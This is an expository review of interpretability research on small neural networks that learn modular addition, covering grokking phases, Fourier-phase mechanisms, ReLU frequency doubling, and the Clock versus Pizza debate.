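Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for the algorithm at earlier stages of training. They used two measures, both calculated from the logits for all pairs, so both concern how the network combines its inputs. The restricted loss is calculated after removing everything except the constant term and the twenty wave terms at the key frequencies. If it is low, those waves alone give the right answers. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies and survive the removal of five, while a network that relies on the addition circuit should do much worse.

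During the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, while the restricted loss and the loss on held-out pairs stayed high. The network was memorizing the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, a phase called circuit formation, the training loss and the loss on held-out pairs stayed flat. The excluded loss rose because the answers to the training pairs came to depend on the key frequencies, while the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the loss on held-out pairs suddenly dropped and the weights shrank faster, as weight decay removed the memorized answers, which were no longer needed.

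The combining circuit thus starts to form thousands of epochs before the network's held-out answers improve. Nanda and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that it formed "well before" grokking. But the restricted loss kept falling throughout cleanup, so it seems safer to call the circuit well advanced at that point than finished. The Gini coefficient of the embeddings increased slowly at first and rose sharply only during cleanup, so a researcher who tracked only how the network represents single numbers would have dated the main change too late.

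These measures were derived from the finished mechanism and then applied to earlier checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes as typical of progress measures. Computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest avoids choosing frequencies in hindsight, and it gave similar curves. That still assumes that the network will end up using waves, and it doesn't predict when grokking will happen. The timing can vary widely. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained five two-layer networks that differed only in their random seed. Four generalized between 20,000 and 210,000 updates after fitting the training data, and the fifth hadn't done so after 400,000.

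The phases don't always occur. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, Nanda and colleagues' transformers never generalized, and in a typical run the excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests that no addition circuit formed. But the million-update run on division shows that a network can generalize without weight decay in some settings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities in such runs have a similar effect to regularization. When the training set contained at least 60% of the pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs rose straight away.

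### Right on swapped pairs, wrong on new ones

In a smaller case, it is easier to see what a network has learned at the end of memorization. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on 75% of the pairs (a,b) modulo 23. The network adds the two input vectors before they reach the neurons, so (a,b) and (b,a) produce identical activations.

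The network memorized the training pairs in two steps. By about update 1,000 it had learned the pairs that were present in both orders, which count twice in the loss. Its accuracy had fallen to zero on training pairs present in only one order, and from about 5% to zero on all held-out pairs. It then memorized the remaining training pairs, and held-out accuracy rose to around 70%.

The network scored 70% on held-out data by learning that swapping the two inputs leaves the answer unchanged, and had not begun to learn addition. It was right on the held-out pairs it had seen in reverse order during training, and failed completely on the others. With 75% of the table in the training set, about 72% of the held-out pairs have such a reversed copy, so swapping accounts for the entire score.

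The same arithmetic probably explains an accuracy reported in Manir and Rupa's study. One of their networks, which also adds its two embeddings, stayed at 19.9% on held-out pairs for thousands of updates before it generalized. They describe this as near chance, but with 97 possible answers chance is about 1%. The network had trained on 20% of the pairs, and it would score 19.8% if it got right only the held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set.

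Generalization follows memorization in two stages, according to He and colleagues. In the first, which lasts until about update 10,000, the training loss still pushes the weights to grow, while weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies in each neuron. Most of the improvement on new pairs happens in this stage. In the second, the training loss is so small that weight decay acts almost alone, the weights shrink, and accuracy rises slowly towards 100%. The sequence differs slightly in the transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation. The two networks differ in design, modulus, amount of data and strength of weight decay, so neither timetable is necessarily general.

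Their account also makes the boundary between memorizing and adding less clear-cut. By the end of memorization, most neurons had begun to favour one frequency, with noise at the others. Their input and output waves were also roughly aligned in the way addition requires. This alignment is part of how the network combines its inputs, not just how it represents each one, yet the network still got no new combinations right. He and colleagues call this state a "perturbed Fourier solution".

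### Spectra and loops

Several papers from 2026 look for signs of grokking that can be measured without knowing the algorithm the network learns. One of them, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, compares successive weight updates and tracks the gap between the second- and third-largest eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and comparably in only one of 24 others. But 18 of those 24 had no weight decay, unlike all the runs that grokked. Of the six that had weight decay and still failed to generalize, one showed the drop, so the measure separates the two groups less well than the full count suggests. It also describes how the weights move, so it would not distinguish a network learning to add from one learning to subtract.

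*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) argues that a fall in spectral entropy drives the delay more directly than growth in the weights does. Spectral entropy measures how evenly variation is spread over different directions. Even if the paper is right, knowing how many directions a network uses doesn't reveal which function of a and b it computes along them.

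Topological measures are more closely related to the task, because they can detect the circle. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) treat the embeddings as a cloud of p points, one for each number. They join all points closer together than some distance, and gradually increase the distance. If the points lie on a ring, the links close into a loop, which persists until the distance is large enough to bridge the hole. In transformers trained modulo 197, the most prominent loop persisted over a range of distances that widened from about 0.08 to 0.20–0.25 as the networks generalized. When Tang and colleagues shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the networks didn't generalize within 60,000 updates, and the relationship between loops and accuracy largely disappeared.

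The shuffling shows that the loop accompanies generalization, not just long training. It doesn't test whether the network combines the two numbers, because each point represents a single number and subtraction would need the same loop. The researchers also applied the method to deeper layers, where the activations depend on both numbers. But the method uses only the distances between points and ignores which pair each point represents, so it can't distinguish a loop ordered by a+b from one ordered by a−b or by b alone.

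*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar loop and adds a "homomorphism error", which measures how far the angles deviate from a linear pattern and falls to zero at grokking. This error takes account of which number each angle belongs to, but it doesn't test whether the network combines the numbers. Once each number's angle is proportional to the number, the angles of a and b add up to the angle of a+b, whether or not any later layer adds them. A test of the combining step has to compare the network's responses to whole pairs with the pairs' sums, as the restricted loss and the Fourier fraction do.

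The timing also suggests that the loop is a poor indicator of when a network learns to combine its inputs. In Tang and colleagues' transformers, held-out accuracy changed about 1,000 updates before the topological measures did. In their networks without attention, the two changed at about the same time.

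## How neurons turn two separate inputs into their sum

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the neurons turn waves in a and waves in b into waves in a+b without multiplying anything. Each neuron's nonlinear function creates waves in a+b, mixed with several unwanted waves. The output weights then combine many neurons' outputs so that the waves in a+b remain and most of the others cancel.

### Squaring the sum of two waves

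The calculation is easiest when the nonlinear function is the square. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives explicit weights with which a two-layer network of squaring neurons adds modulo p. The network has separate input weights for the two numbers. Take one neuron with frequency w = 2πk/p, and let its input weights be cos(wa+φ₁) for the first number and cos(wb+φ₂) for the second. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ set where each wave starts. The neuron adds the two waves and squares the total:

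(cos(wa+φ₁) + cos(wb+φ₂))² = 1 + ½cos(2wa+2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb+2φ₂) + cos(w(a+b)+φ₁+φ₂) + cos(w(a−b)+φ₁−φ₂)

The last two terms are a wave in the sum and a wave in the difference, and they are equally large. To favour the sum, Gromov makes the output weight from this neuron to candidate c equal to cos(wc+φ₁+φ₂). The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so the wave in a+b contributes

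½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(a+b+c)+2φ₁+2φ₂)

to the logit of c. The phases have dropped out of the first term, which happens nowhere else:

| Part of the squared total | Phases that remain after multiplying by the output weight |
|---|---|
| the constant 1 | φ₁+φ₂ |
| wave in 2a | φ₁−φ₂ and 3φ₁+φ₂ |
| wave in 2b | φ₂−φ₁ and φ₁+3φ₂ |
| wave in a+b | none, and 2φ₁+2φ₂ |
| wave in a−b | −2φ₂ and 2φ₁ |

Now suppose that many neurons share the frequency w, with phases φ₁ and φ₂ scattered independently around the circle. Every term that still contains a phase is positive for some neurons and negative for others, and averages to zero. The average contribution to the logit of c is therefore

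½cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is largest at the correct answer. Using all (p−1)/2 frequencies makes the lead much bigger, because the waves cos(w(a+b−c)) add up to (p−1)/2 at the correct c and to −½ at every other candidate.

With a limited number of neurons, the cancellation is only approximate, and Gromov's formula becomes more accurate as the layer gets wider. Trained networks need fewer neurons than the formula does with random phases. According to Gromov, this is because training finds phases that cancel better than random ones.

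### The operation is in the phases

If only the output weight changes, to cos(wc+φ₁−φ₂), the phases drop out of the wave in a−b instead. The average contribution becomes ½cos(w(a−b−c)), so the network subtracts b from a. Its input weights are the same as before, so a plot of the embeddings could not distinguish the two networks. A plot of the output weights alone could not either, because they are waves with scattered phases in both cases. The networks differ in how each neuron's output phase relates to its two input phases.

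Trained networks show the relation that addition needs. Gromov trained squaring networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, a more elaborate update rule, and measured the difference between each neuron's output phase and φ₁+φ₂. The differences clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks trained on the full table with separate weights for each input.

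In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Gromov showed only that the weights are roughly single-frequency, not that trained networks follow the formula. The objection overlooks the phase measurements, which are evidence about the operation itself. But they are right that rough agreement between weights doesn't establish how well the formula accounts for the outputs.

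*Assign and Add* (2026) is less convincing. It finds that one neuron of a trained transformer matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly, and infers that the model contains the same circuit. But the match is for the neuron's value before the nonlinear function, where the formula is cos(wa+φ₁)+cos(wb+φ₂), which only adds a function of a to a function of b. The match would be equally good in a network that subtracts.

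In Gromov's construction, the per-input representation can also change while the combining step stays the same. To compute a²+b² modulo p, it is enough to replace a with a² and b with b² in the input waves and keep the output weights. Training finds such solutions too. For (a+b)², only the output weights have to change, but the formula then gets about half the answers right, because a nonzero square has two square roots modulo an odd prime and the network has no way to determine which one to use.

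### The same calculation with a ReLU

The networks that Yip and colleagues studied are transformers with ReLU neurons in which attention always gives both numbers the weight ½. Since both numbers use the same embedding, their waves reach a neuron with equal phases. Up to a constant, the neuron receives

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2 · cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

For a given pair of inputs, the first cosine is the same for every neuron with this frequency. The second cosine varies with half their sum, so the layer still has to double that cosine's frequency.

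A ReLU can do this because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates overtones, as clipping does to a musical note:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + …

With θ = w(a+b)/2+φ, the overtone cos 2θ equals cos(w(a+b)+2φ), a wave in a+b with phase 2φ. An output weight of cos(wc+2φ) matches it. All the other terms keep some multiple of φ after the multiplication, so they vanish when one averages over neurons with evenly spread phases. The result is

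(2/3π) · |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The absolute value appears because a negative first factor only turns the wave upside down, which is the same as adding half a turn to φ. The output weight depends on 2φ, which then changes by a full turn, so the weight stays the same. The rule that the output phase is twice the input phase is Gromov's rule with φ₁ = φ₂.

Because of the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the correct answer's lead depends on the difference between the inputs. For some pairs the factor is close to zero, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues use this factor to distinguish Pizza from Clock. The factor arises because the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, rather than from the ReLU. If the phases are independent, the average also runs over their difference, which replaces the factor by its mean, 2/π, and leaves (4/3π²) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which does not depend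 on a−b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with such random phases gives the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

### Neurons as rectangles

Averaging over every possible phase is an integral, but a real layer has a few hundred neurons at most phases it happens to have learned. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the layer as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by covering it with rectangles. The curve is

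h(φ) = ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2+φ)) · cos(wc+2φ),

and the exact area under it over a full turn is ⅔cos(w(a+b−c)). Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase determines where on the curve the height is measured, and the size of its weights determines the width.

The main network that Yip and colleagues study has 512 neurons and correctly adds all 3,481 pairs of inputs modulo 59. It relies on four frequencies. In most neurons, one frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and over 98% in its output weights. For the frequency k=12, the output phases are almost exactly twice the input phases (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.049. This spacing is about as uneven as that of randomly scattered points, but there are enough phases that, across all inputs, the rectangle approximation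 differed from the integral by only 3–5% of the integral's average size.

### What a compact proof guarantees

Trying every input gives the exact error but requires no explanation of the network. A compact proof uses an explanation to derive a guarantee about the network's behaviour, with less computation than running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues take this standard from earlier work by Gross and others on small networks that find the largest of several integers. By this standard, a better explanation leaves less to check, and an explanation has not simplified anything if the shortest available proof is to run all the cases.

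The integration account requires less computation because the curve is smooth, with a slope never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. Within one rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons, and the total holds for all pairs and all candidates. A second term covers the neurons whose output phase is not exactly double the input phase.

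The resulting bounds on the error are between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is informative, because predicting that the integral is always zero would give an error of 100%. Still, the bounds are over ten times larger than the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say this is because they don't know how to efficiently calculate where the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

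The proof also covers only part of the network. A ReLU can be written as ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the bounds concern the |x|/2 term at each neuron's main frequency. The paper leaves a bound on the complete logits to future work. So the compact proof supports the account of how the layer doubles frequencies, but the evidence that the network always adds correctly is still a test of all 3,481 pairs.

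Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, which gives a sense of how typical this one is. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in 27 more, fewer than ten neurons failed to match. Of the 100, 78 showed the doubled phases clearly (R² above 0.9) at every key frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases. Yip and colleagues conclude that most trained networks integrate this way. But at most 54 of the 151, just over a third, pass every check. The evenness check may be too strict, though, because the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies in the 100 networks.

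### A vote among neurons

He and colleagues also trained their network of 512 ReLU neurons on the full addition table modulo 23. As in the transformers with constant attention, a and b shared their input weights. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies, the phases within each frequency were nearly evenly spread, and the output phases were twice the input phases.

To find out what the neurons do together, He and colleagues analyse a version with squaring neurons. One neuron's contribution to the logit of c is then proportional to

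cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets reliably favours the correct answer, and the second is twice as large, so a single neuron often gives its highest score to a wrong candidate. The errors depend on the phase φ but the useful term doesn't, so combining neurons with different phases cancels the errors and keeps the useful term. This is what He and colleagues call majority voting. In the squaring version, three neurons with phases 0°, 60° and 120° are enough for one frequency, because their doubled phases (0°, 120° and 240°) cancel exactly, as do their quadrupled phases.

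Even when the output combines all frequencies, the logits have false peaks at 2a and 2b. The logits are proportional to −1, plus p/2 at the correct answer and p/4 at each of 2a and 2b. For 8+6 modulo 23, the correct answer 14 gets 10.5, the false candidates 16 and 12 get 4.75 each, and all the others get −1. The correct answer has the largest logit, and larger weights increase its margin. Each false peak depends on only one input, so together they form an additive function. They are the squaring network's counterpart to the dependence on a−b, and they disappear on average if the two inputs have independent phases.

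Trained ReLU networks partly correct this flaw. Yip and colleagues found that around 84% of neurons also respond to a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, with input phase 2φ+π. The linear half of the ReLU passes this wave on unchanged. In the logit of c, it becomes a negative multiple of cos(w(c−2a)) + cos(w(c−2b)), the same waves that make up the false peaks. The effect is visible in the main network, where the logits from the |x|/2 half alone fit the formula better with the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| (R² of 0.99, against 0.85 without it), but the complete logits fit better without it (0.98, against 0.86 with it). The additive term from the second frequency makes the correct answer's lead more even across pairs, though it couldn't add two numbers modulo p by itself.

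### Testing the vote

He and colleagues tested the account by replacing the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and eˣ. It dropped to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about what guessing among 23 candidates would give.

The network was certain to fail with x, which makes it additive. Its failure with x³ is more informative, because cubing does create interactions between a and b. But x³ is an odd function, so it produces only odd overtones, with phases φ and 3φ, and an output weight with phase 2φ can't cancel either of them. The test therefore shows that the network has to mix its inputs in a way the output weights can use, and not just mix them in some way. The network had seen the whole table in training, so the test didn't measure performance on held-out pairs.

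In a second set of tests, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand and varied the neurons' frequencies and phases. With one frequency the loss was 1.64, with four it was 0.029, and with all 11 it was about 10⁻¹⁴. When they used all the frequencies but restricted the phases to the range from 0 to 0.4π, the loss was 4.82, worse than giving all 23 candidates equal probability (3.14). Oddly, a range of 1.2π gave a lower loss than the wider range of 1.6π. The account can probably explain this, because it is mainly the doubled phases that have to cancel, and they cancel slightly better over the narrower range. If each doubled phase is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the average arrow has length 0.16 for the range of 1.2π and 0.19 for 1.6π. These experiments show which arrangement of neurons works best, but the swapped functions are better evidence that a trained network relies on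 it.

### Why the phases line up

The phase relation isn't built into the network, so training has to produce it. He and colleagues derive how this happens for squaring neurons with small initial weights. At that stage, each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently of the others. Let α be the size of its input wave, β the size of its output wave, and D = 2φ−ψ the misalignment between twice the input phase φ and the output phase ψ. Then, approximately,

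dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D.

When α and β start out equal, the bracket in the last line is positive, so D moves towards zero. The waves grow fastest when D is near zero, and larger waves make D approach zero faster. A frequency that starts with large waves and D near zero therefore outgrows the others and dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets. The process that selects a neuron's frequency also gives it the phase relation for addition.

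### A single neuron that selects no frequency

A neuron trained on modular addition does not always end up with a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves this for a network with one ReLU neuron, trained without weight decay on the full addition table modulo a prime p of at least 5. The proof refutes the conjecture that if the neuron responds to at least one pair at the start, its weights almost surely converge to a single frequency, apart from their overall size and a constant.

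Memana's construction starts with a neuron that is active only on the pair (0,0) and whose output weights lower the score of the correct answer, 0. Training can reduce the loss on this pair by making the neuron less active, and its activation reaches zero in a finite time. The neuron is then inactive on every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing. Its input weights have one value at 0 and another at all other numbers. Such a spike contains every frequency equally, so each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies has a share of 2/(p−1). For p=113, that is under 2%.

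The same thing happens for all starting weights close enough to these, so it has a positive probability under random initialization. An appendix, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana revised, adds a case in which the neuron stays active forever, but only on one pair. It memorizes the answer to that pair, and its spectrum again becomes flat. The appendix also extends the first case to ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. It doesn't cover Adam, training on small batches, or smooth activation functions like softplus that are positive everywhere.

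The result shows that training alone doesn't force every neuron into a single frequency, but it doesn't show that this failure is common. The proofs use starting weights that let exactly one input pair activate the neuron. With ordinary random weights, about half of all pairs activate it. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, the chance of exactly one active pair is at most p²/2ᵖ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for p=113. Neurons might fail to align in other, more frequent ways, but Memana doesn't estimate how often.

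The counterexample also doesn't contradict the analysis by He and colleagues, which concerns squaring neurons, because these have no range of inputs on which they output zero. A single neuron couldn't solve the task anyway, since its one output number would have to serve p different answers. In wide networks, the pressure towards single frequencies has a different source. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that, in a layer with enough neurons, the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers uses one frequency per neuron and includes every frequency. For two numbers, 4(p−1) neurons are enough, which is 448 for p=113. The theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches this solution.

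## Clock and Pizza: one input representation, two proposed ways of combining

When ReLU neurons have equal phases, the correct answer's lead depends on a−b through the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in one trained transformer but not in another, although both networks put the numbers on circles. They concluded that the two networks combine their inputs by different algorithms, which they call the Clock and the Pizza. Another group has since argued that both networks combine their inputs in the same way. The two groups disagree partly about the facts and partly about when two algorithms count as the same.

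### Adding angles or taking a midpoint

Both networks are one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues trained them on 80% of the 3,481 pairs, and both got all the held-out pairs right. Model B has ordinary attention, which computes its weights from the inputs. Model A has constant attention, with every weight set to 1, so its attention layer only adds vectors and any interaction between the inputs has to come from the ReLU neurons.

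The two networks have almost the same kind of embeddings. Zhong and colleagues use a "circularity" score, which is 1 when the embeddings' first four principal components (the directions in which they vary most) are cosine waves. Both networks score about 0.998.

The Clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. It adds the angles of the two numbers, with attention doing the multiplication, and at one frequency the logit of candidate c is

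Clock: cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which lies at

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The last bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. The number in front of it depends only on the difference and determines how far from the centre the midpoint lies and on which side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the p lines for the p answers divide the disc like a pizza.

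In modulo 13 addition, 4+4, 1+7 and 10+11 all give 8. At frequency 1, the midpoint of 4 and 4 is the point for 4 itself, on the rim of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 lies in the same direction from the centre, but only 0.12 of the way to the rim. The midpoint of 10 and 11 lies close to the rim on the opposite side. All three midpoints are on the same line through the centre, so to output 8 for each pair, the network has to identify that line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

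A ReLU layer can do this with the frequency doubling described earlier, which turns the half-angle w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b) and removes the sign in front. It can, for example, use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. The logits become

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

Both formulas rank the correct answer first, except that the Pizza formula produces a tie when the factor is zero, which can't happen with an odd modulus. They differ in how far the correct answer leads the others.

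Zhong and colleagues traced the doubling through the weights of a related network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the result through two ReLU layers. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss. In the first ReLU layer, 44 neurons were used for one of the circles. For a point at angle t, the weighted sum of their outputs was close to 8 · cos(2t+2), which completes two cycles each time the point goes once around the circle. This is better evidence for the Pizza than a pattern in the logits, because it comes from the step that combines the numbers.

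### Several circles

The pair (1,7) is hard for the Pizza at frequency 1. The two numbers are almost opposite, so their midpoint lies near the centre, where all the lines meet and a small error can put it in the wrong slice. At frequency 2 the angle between them doubles to nearly a full turn, which makes them neighbours. In the table, the lead is the difference between the logit of 8 and the next-highest logit.

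| Pair | Factor at frequency 1 | Factor at frequency 2 | Lead with frequency 1 alone | Lead with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| (1,7) | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.35 |

With one circle, the lead for (4,4) is about eight times the lead for (1,7), but with two circles of equal weight it is only about one and a half times. Extra circles also help a Clock network by lowering the scores of the wrong candidates, but a Clock network gives both pairs the same lead even with one circle.

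Zhong and colleagues tested this with "circle isolation". They replaced a trained network's embeddings with their projection onto two principal components, which leaves one circle, and left the other weights unchanged. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With the first six principal components, which hold three circles, Model A reached 91.4%. Model B got 100% with its first six components, and with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on a−b.

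But the correct logit in Model B did vary with a+b after isolation, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles almost exactly and that only the last step, turning the angle into scores, loses accuracy when circles are missing. If so, all pairs with the same sum would have the same error.

Model A has a further way to help nearly opposite pairs. Each of its three main circles has an "accompanying" circle at twice the frequency, which the later weights use without any multiplication or absolute value. Its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

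−½[cos(w(c−2a)) + cos(w(c−2b))] = −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)),

where w belongs to the main circle. This has the same form as the additive term in Yip and colleagues' networks, and it also evens out the leads, as long as it is weaker than the main circle. For (1,7) modulo 13 it adds 0.97 to the correct answer's logit, and for (4,4) it subtracts 1.

This formula explains over 97% of the variance in Model A's logits when only an accompanying circle remains. The network got 16.7% of the pairs right with only the three accompanying circles and 99.7% with only the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues don't explain why the second figure is higher than the 91.4% for the first six components, but those components need not be the main circles. The accompanying circles matter slightly more early in training. In a constant-attention network at epoch 600, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7%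 to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form to correct the main circles' errors and that weight decay later makes them mostly redundant.

### What the two metrics measure

Zhong and colleagues defined two scores to classify many networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. For a triple (a,b,c), they compute the gradient of c's logit with respect to the embedding of a and with respect to the embedding of b. The score is the cosine similarity of these two gradients, averaged over triples. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

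A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings must score 100%, because the same change to either embedding has the same effect on the sum. Model A scored 99.37% on 100 randomly chosen triples. This is unsurprising because its constant attention adds the embeddings, and only a bypass that carries the second number's vector around the attention layer treats the two numbers differently.

For the Clock formula, the gradient with respect to a has angle w(c−b), and the gradient with respect to b has angle w(c−a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs, so an exact Clock would score 0 with any number of circles. Model B scored 33.36%, which is too high to be explained by sampling error. It is clearly not a pure Pizza nor, at least by this measure, a pure Clock.

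The score also has a more basic limitation. It depends on gradients, which describe how the network would respond to embeddings slightly different from those of any actual number. Two networks could therefore have identical logits for every pair of numbers and still have different gradients.

Distance irrelevance uses only actual pairs. For each difference d, one takes the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit over all pairs whose numbers differ by d. The average of these, divided by the standard deviation over all p² pairs, is the distance irrelevance:

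q = (1/p) · Σ_d std(correct logits with difference d) / std(all correct logits).

q is 0 if the correct logit depends only on a−b, as in the Pizza formula, and close to 1 if it is unrelated to a−b. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85, which means that a−b can explain at most 97% of the variance in Model A's correct logits and at most 28% in Model B's.

In an exact Clock network, all correct logits are equal, so q is zero divided by zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes the network's deviations from the Clock formula. A high score shows that a−b explains little of those deviations, but not how large they are. Random noise in otherwise constant logits would score close to 1.

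Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas with all 205,379 of Model A's logits after isolating each main circle. The Pizza formula explained 99.2–99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula 75.4–75.6%. The second range shouldn't be read as evidence of a partial Clock, because both formulas contain cos(w(a+b−c)). The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so in logits that follow the Pizza formula exactly, a rescaled Clock formula still explains a share of

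(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) obtained the same 0.81 by fitting Clock waves to artificial Pizza logits and by fitting Pizza waves to artificial Clock logits. It therefore tests how much the Pizza waves add to a fit that already includes the Clock waves. They raised the explained variance by 0.19 in an artificial Pizza table and by 0.001 in noise. In the paper's own networks, trained modulo 31, they added at most 0.0012. Distance irrelevance in these networks was between 0.976 and 0.990, about what noise would give. Zhong and colleagues' measures therefore detect a real difference between networks, which a single explained-variance figure might not have shown.

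### Between constant and ordinary attention

Models A and B are two examples, and Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what decides between them. They interpolated between the two designs with an attention rate α, replacing the attention weights M by

αM + (1−α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. Model A has α=0 and Model B has α=1. In one-layer transformers of width 128 (the length of the embeddings), low rates mostly produced Pizza scores and high rates Clock scores, with a fairly sharp transition. When they also varied the width between 32 and 512, the transition moved to higher attention rates in wider networks, along a nearly straight boundary. Zhong and colleagues think that wider layers help the ReLU neurons more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers however long the vectors are.

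There is no natural gap between the two classes, so the boundary depends on cut-offs. For their plots, Zhong and colleagues counted a network as a Pizza if its distance irrelevance was below 0.6 or, on the other measure, if its gradient symmetricity was above 98%. Elsewhere they say that distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and from 0.4 to 1 for Clocks. They also allow for hybrids, in which some circles work like a Clock and others like a Pizza.

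Networks with ordinary, full attention don't always learn a Clock either. After several tries at width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues got one that scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance and 0.995 on gradient symmetricity, which clearly makes it a Pizza. In another, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

In a network without attention, Zhong and colleagues concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. A single ReLU layer then gave very high distance irrelevance, though the embeddings were often not circular. This is probably because separate weights for the two numbers allow independent phases, which remove the dependence on a−b. A network can therefore have Clock-like logits without multiplication in an attention layer, so distance irrelevance alone can't identify the Clock mechanism.

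These comparisons also leave out most of the transformers that solved the task. Only 34% of those with one layer, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings circular enough to include. Some of the rest had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, explain the curves as a plotting effect. A circle at one frequency takes up two principal components, and plotting one component from each of two circles gives a looping curve (a Lissajous figure) even though both circles are intact. This probably accounts for many of the pictures, but it doesn't explain why the networks failed the circularity test. That test checks each component separately, so a pure-wave component passes regardless of the other components' frequencies.

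### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks are versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders modulo those factors determine its remainder modulo n. For example, since 12 = 3·4, one can find 8+6 modulo 12 by adding modulo 3, where 2+0=2, and modulo 4, where 0+2=2. The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4.

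The numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given factor form a coset. Modulo 12, the coset of 2 for the factor 3 is {2, 5, 8, 11}. A wave with frequency 4 has the same height at all four numbers, so a neuron that responds to this wave can identify the coset but not which of its members is the answer. A neuron at frequency 3 does the same for the factor 4, and the answer is the only number in both neurons' cosets.

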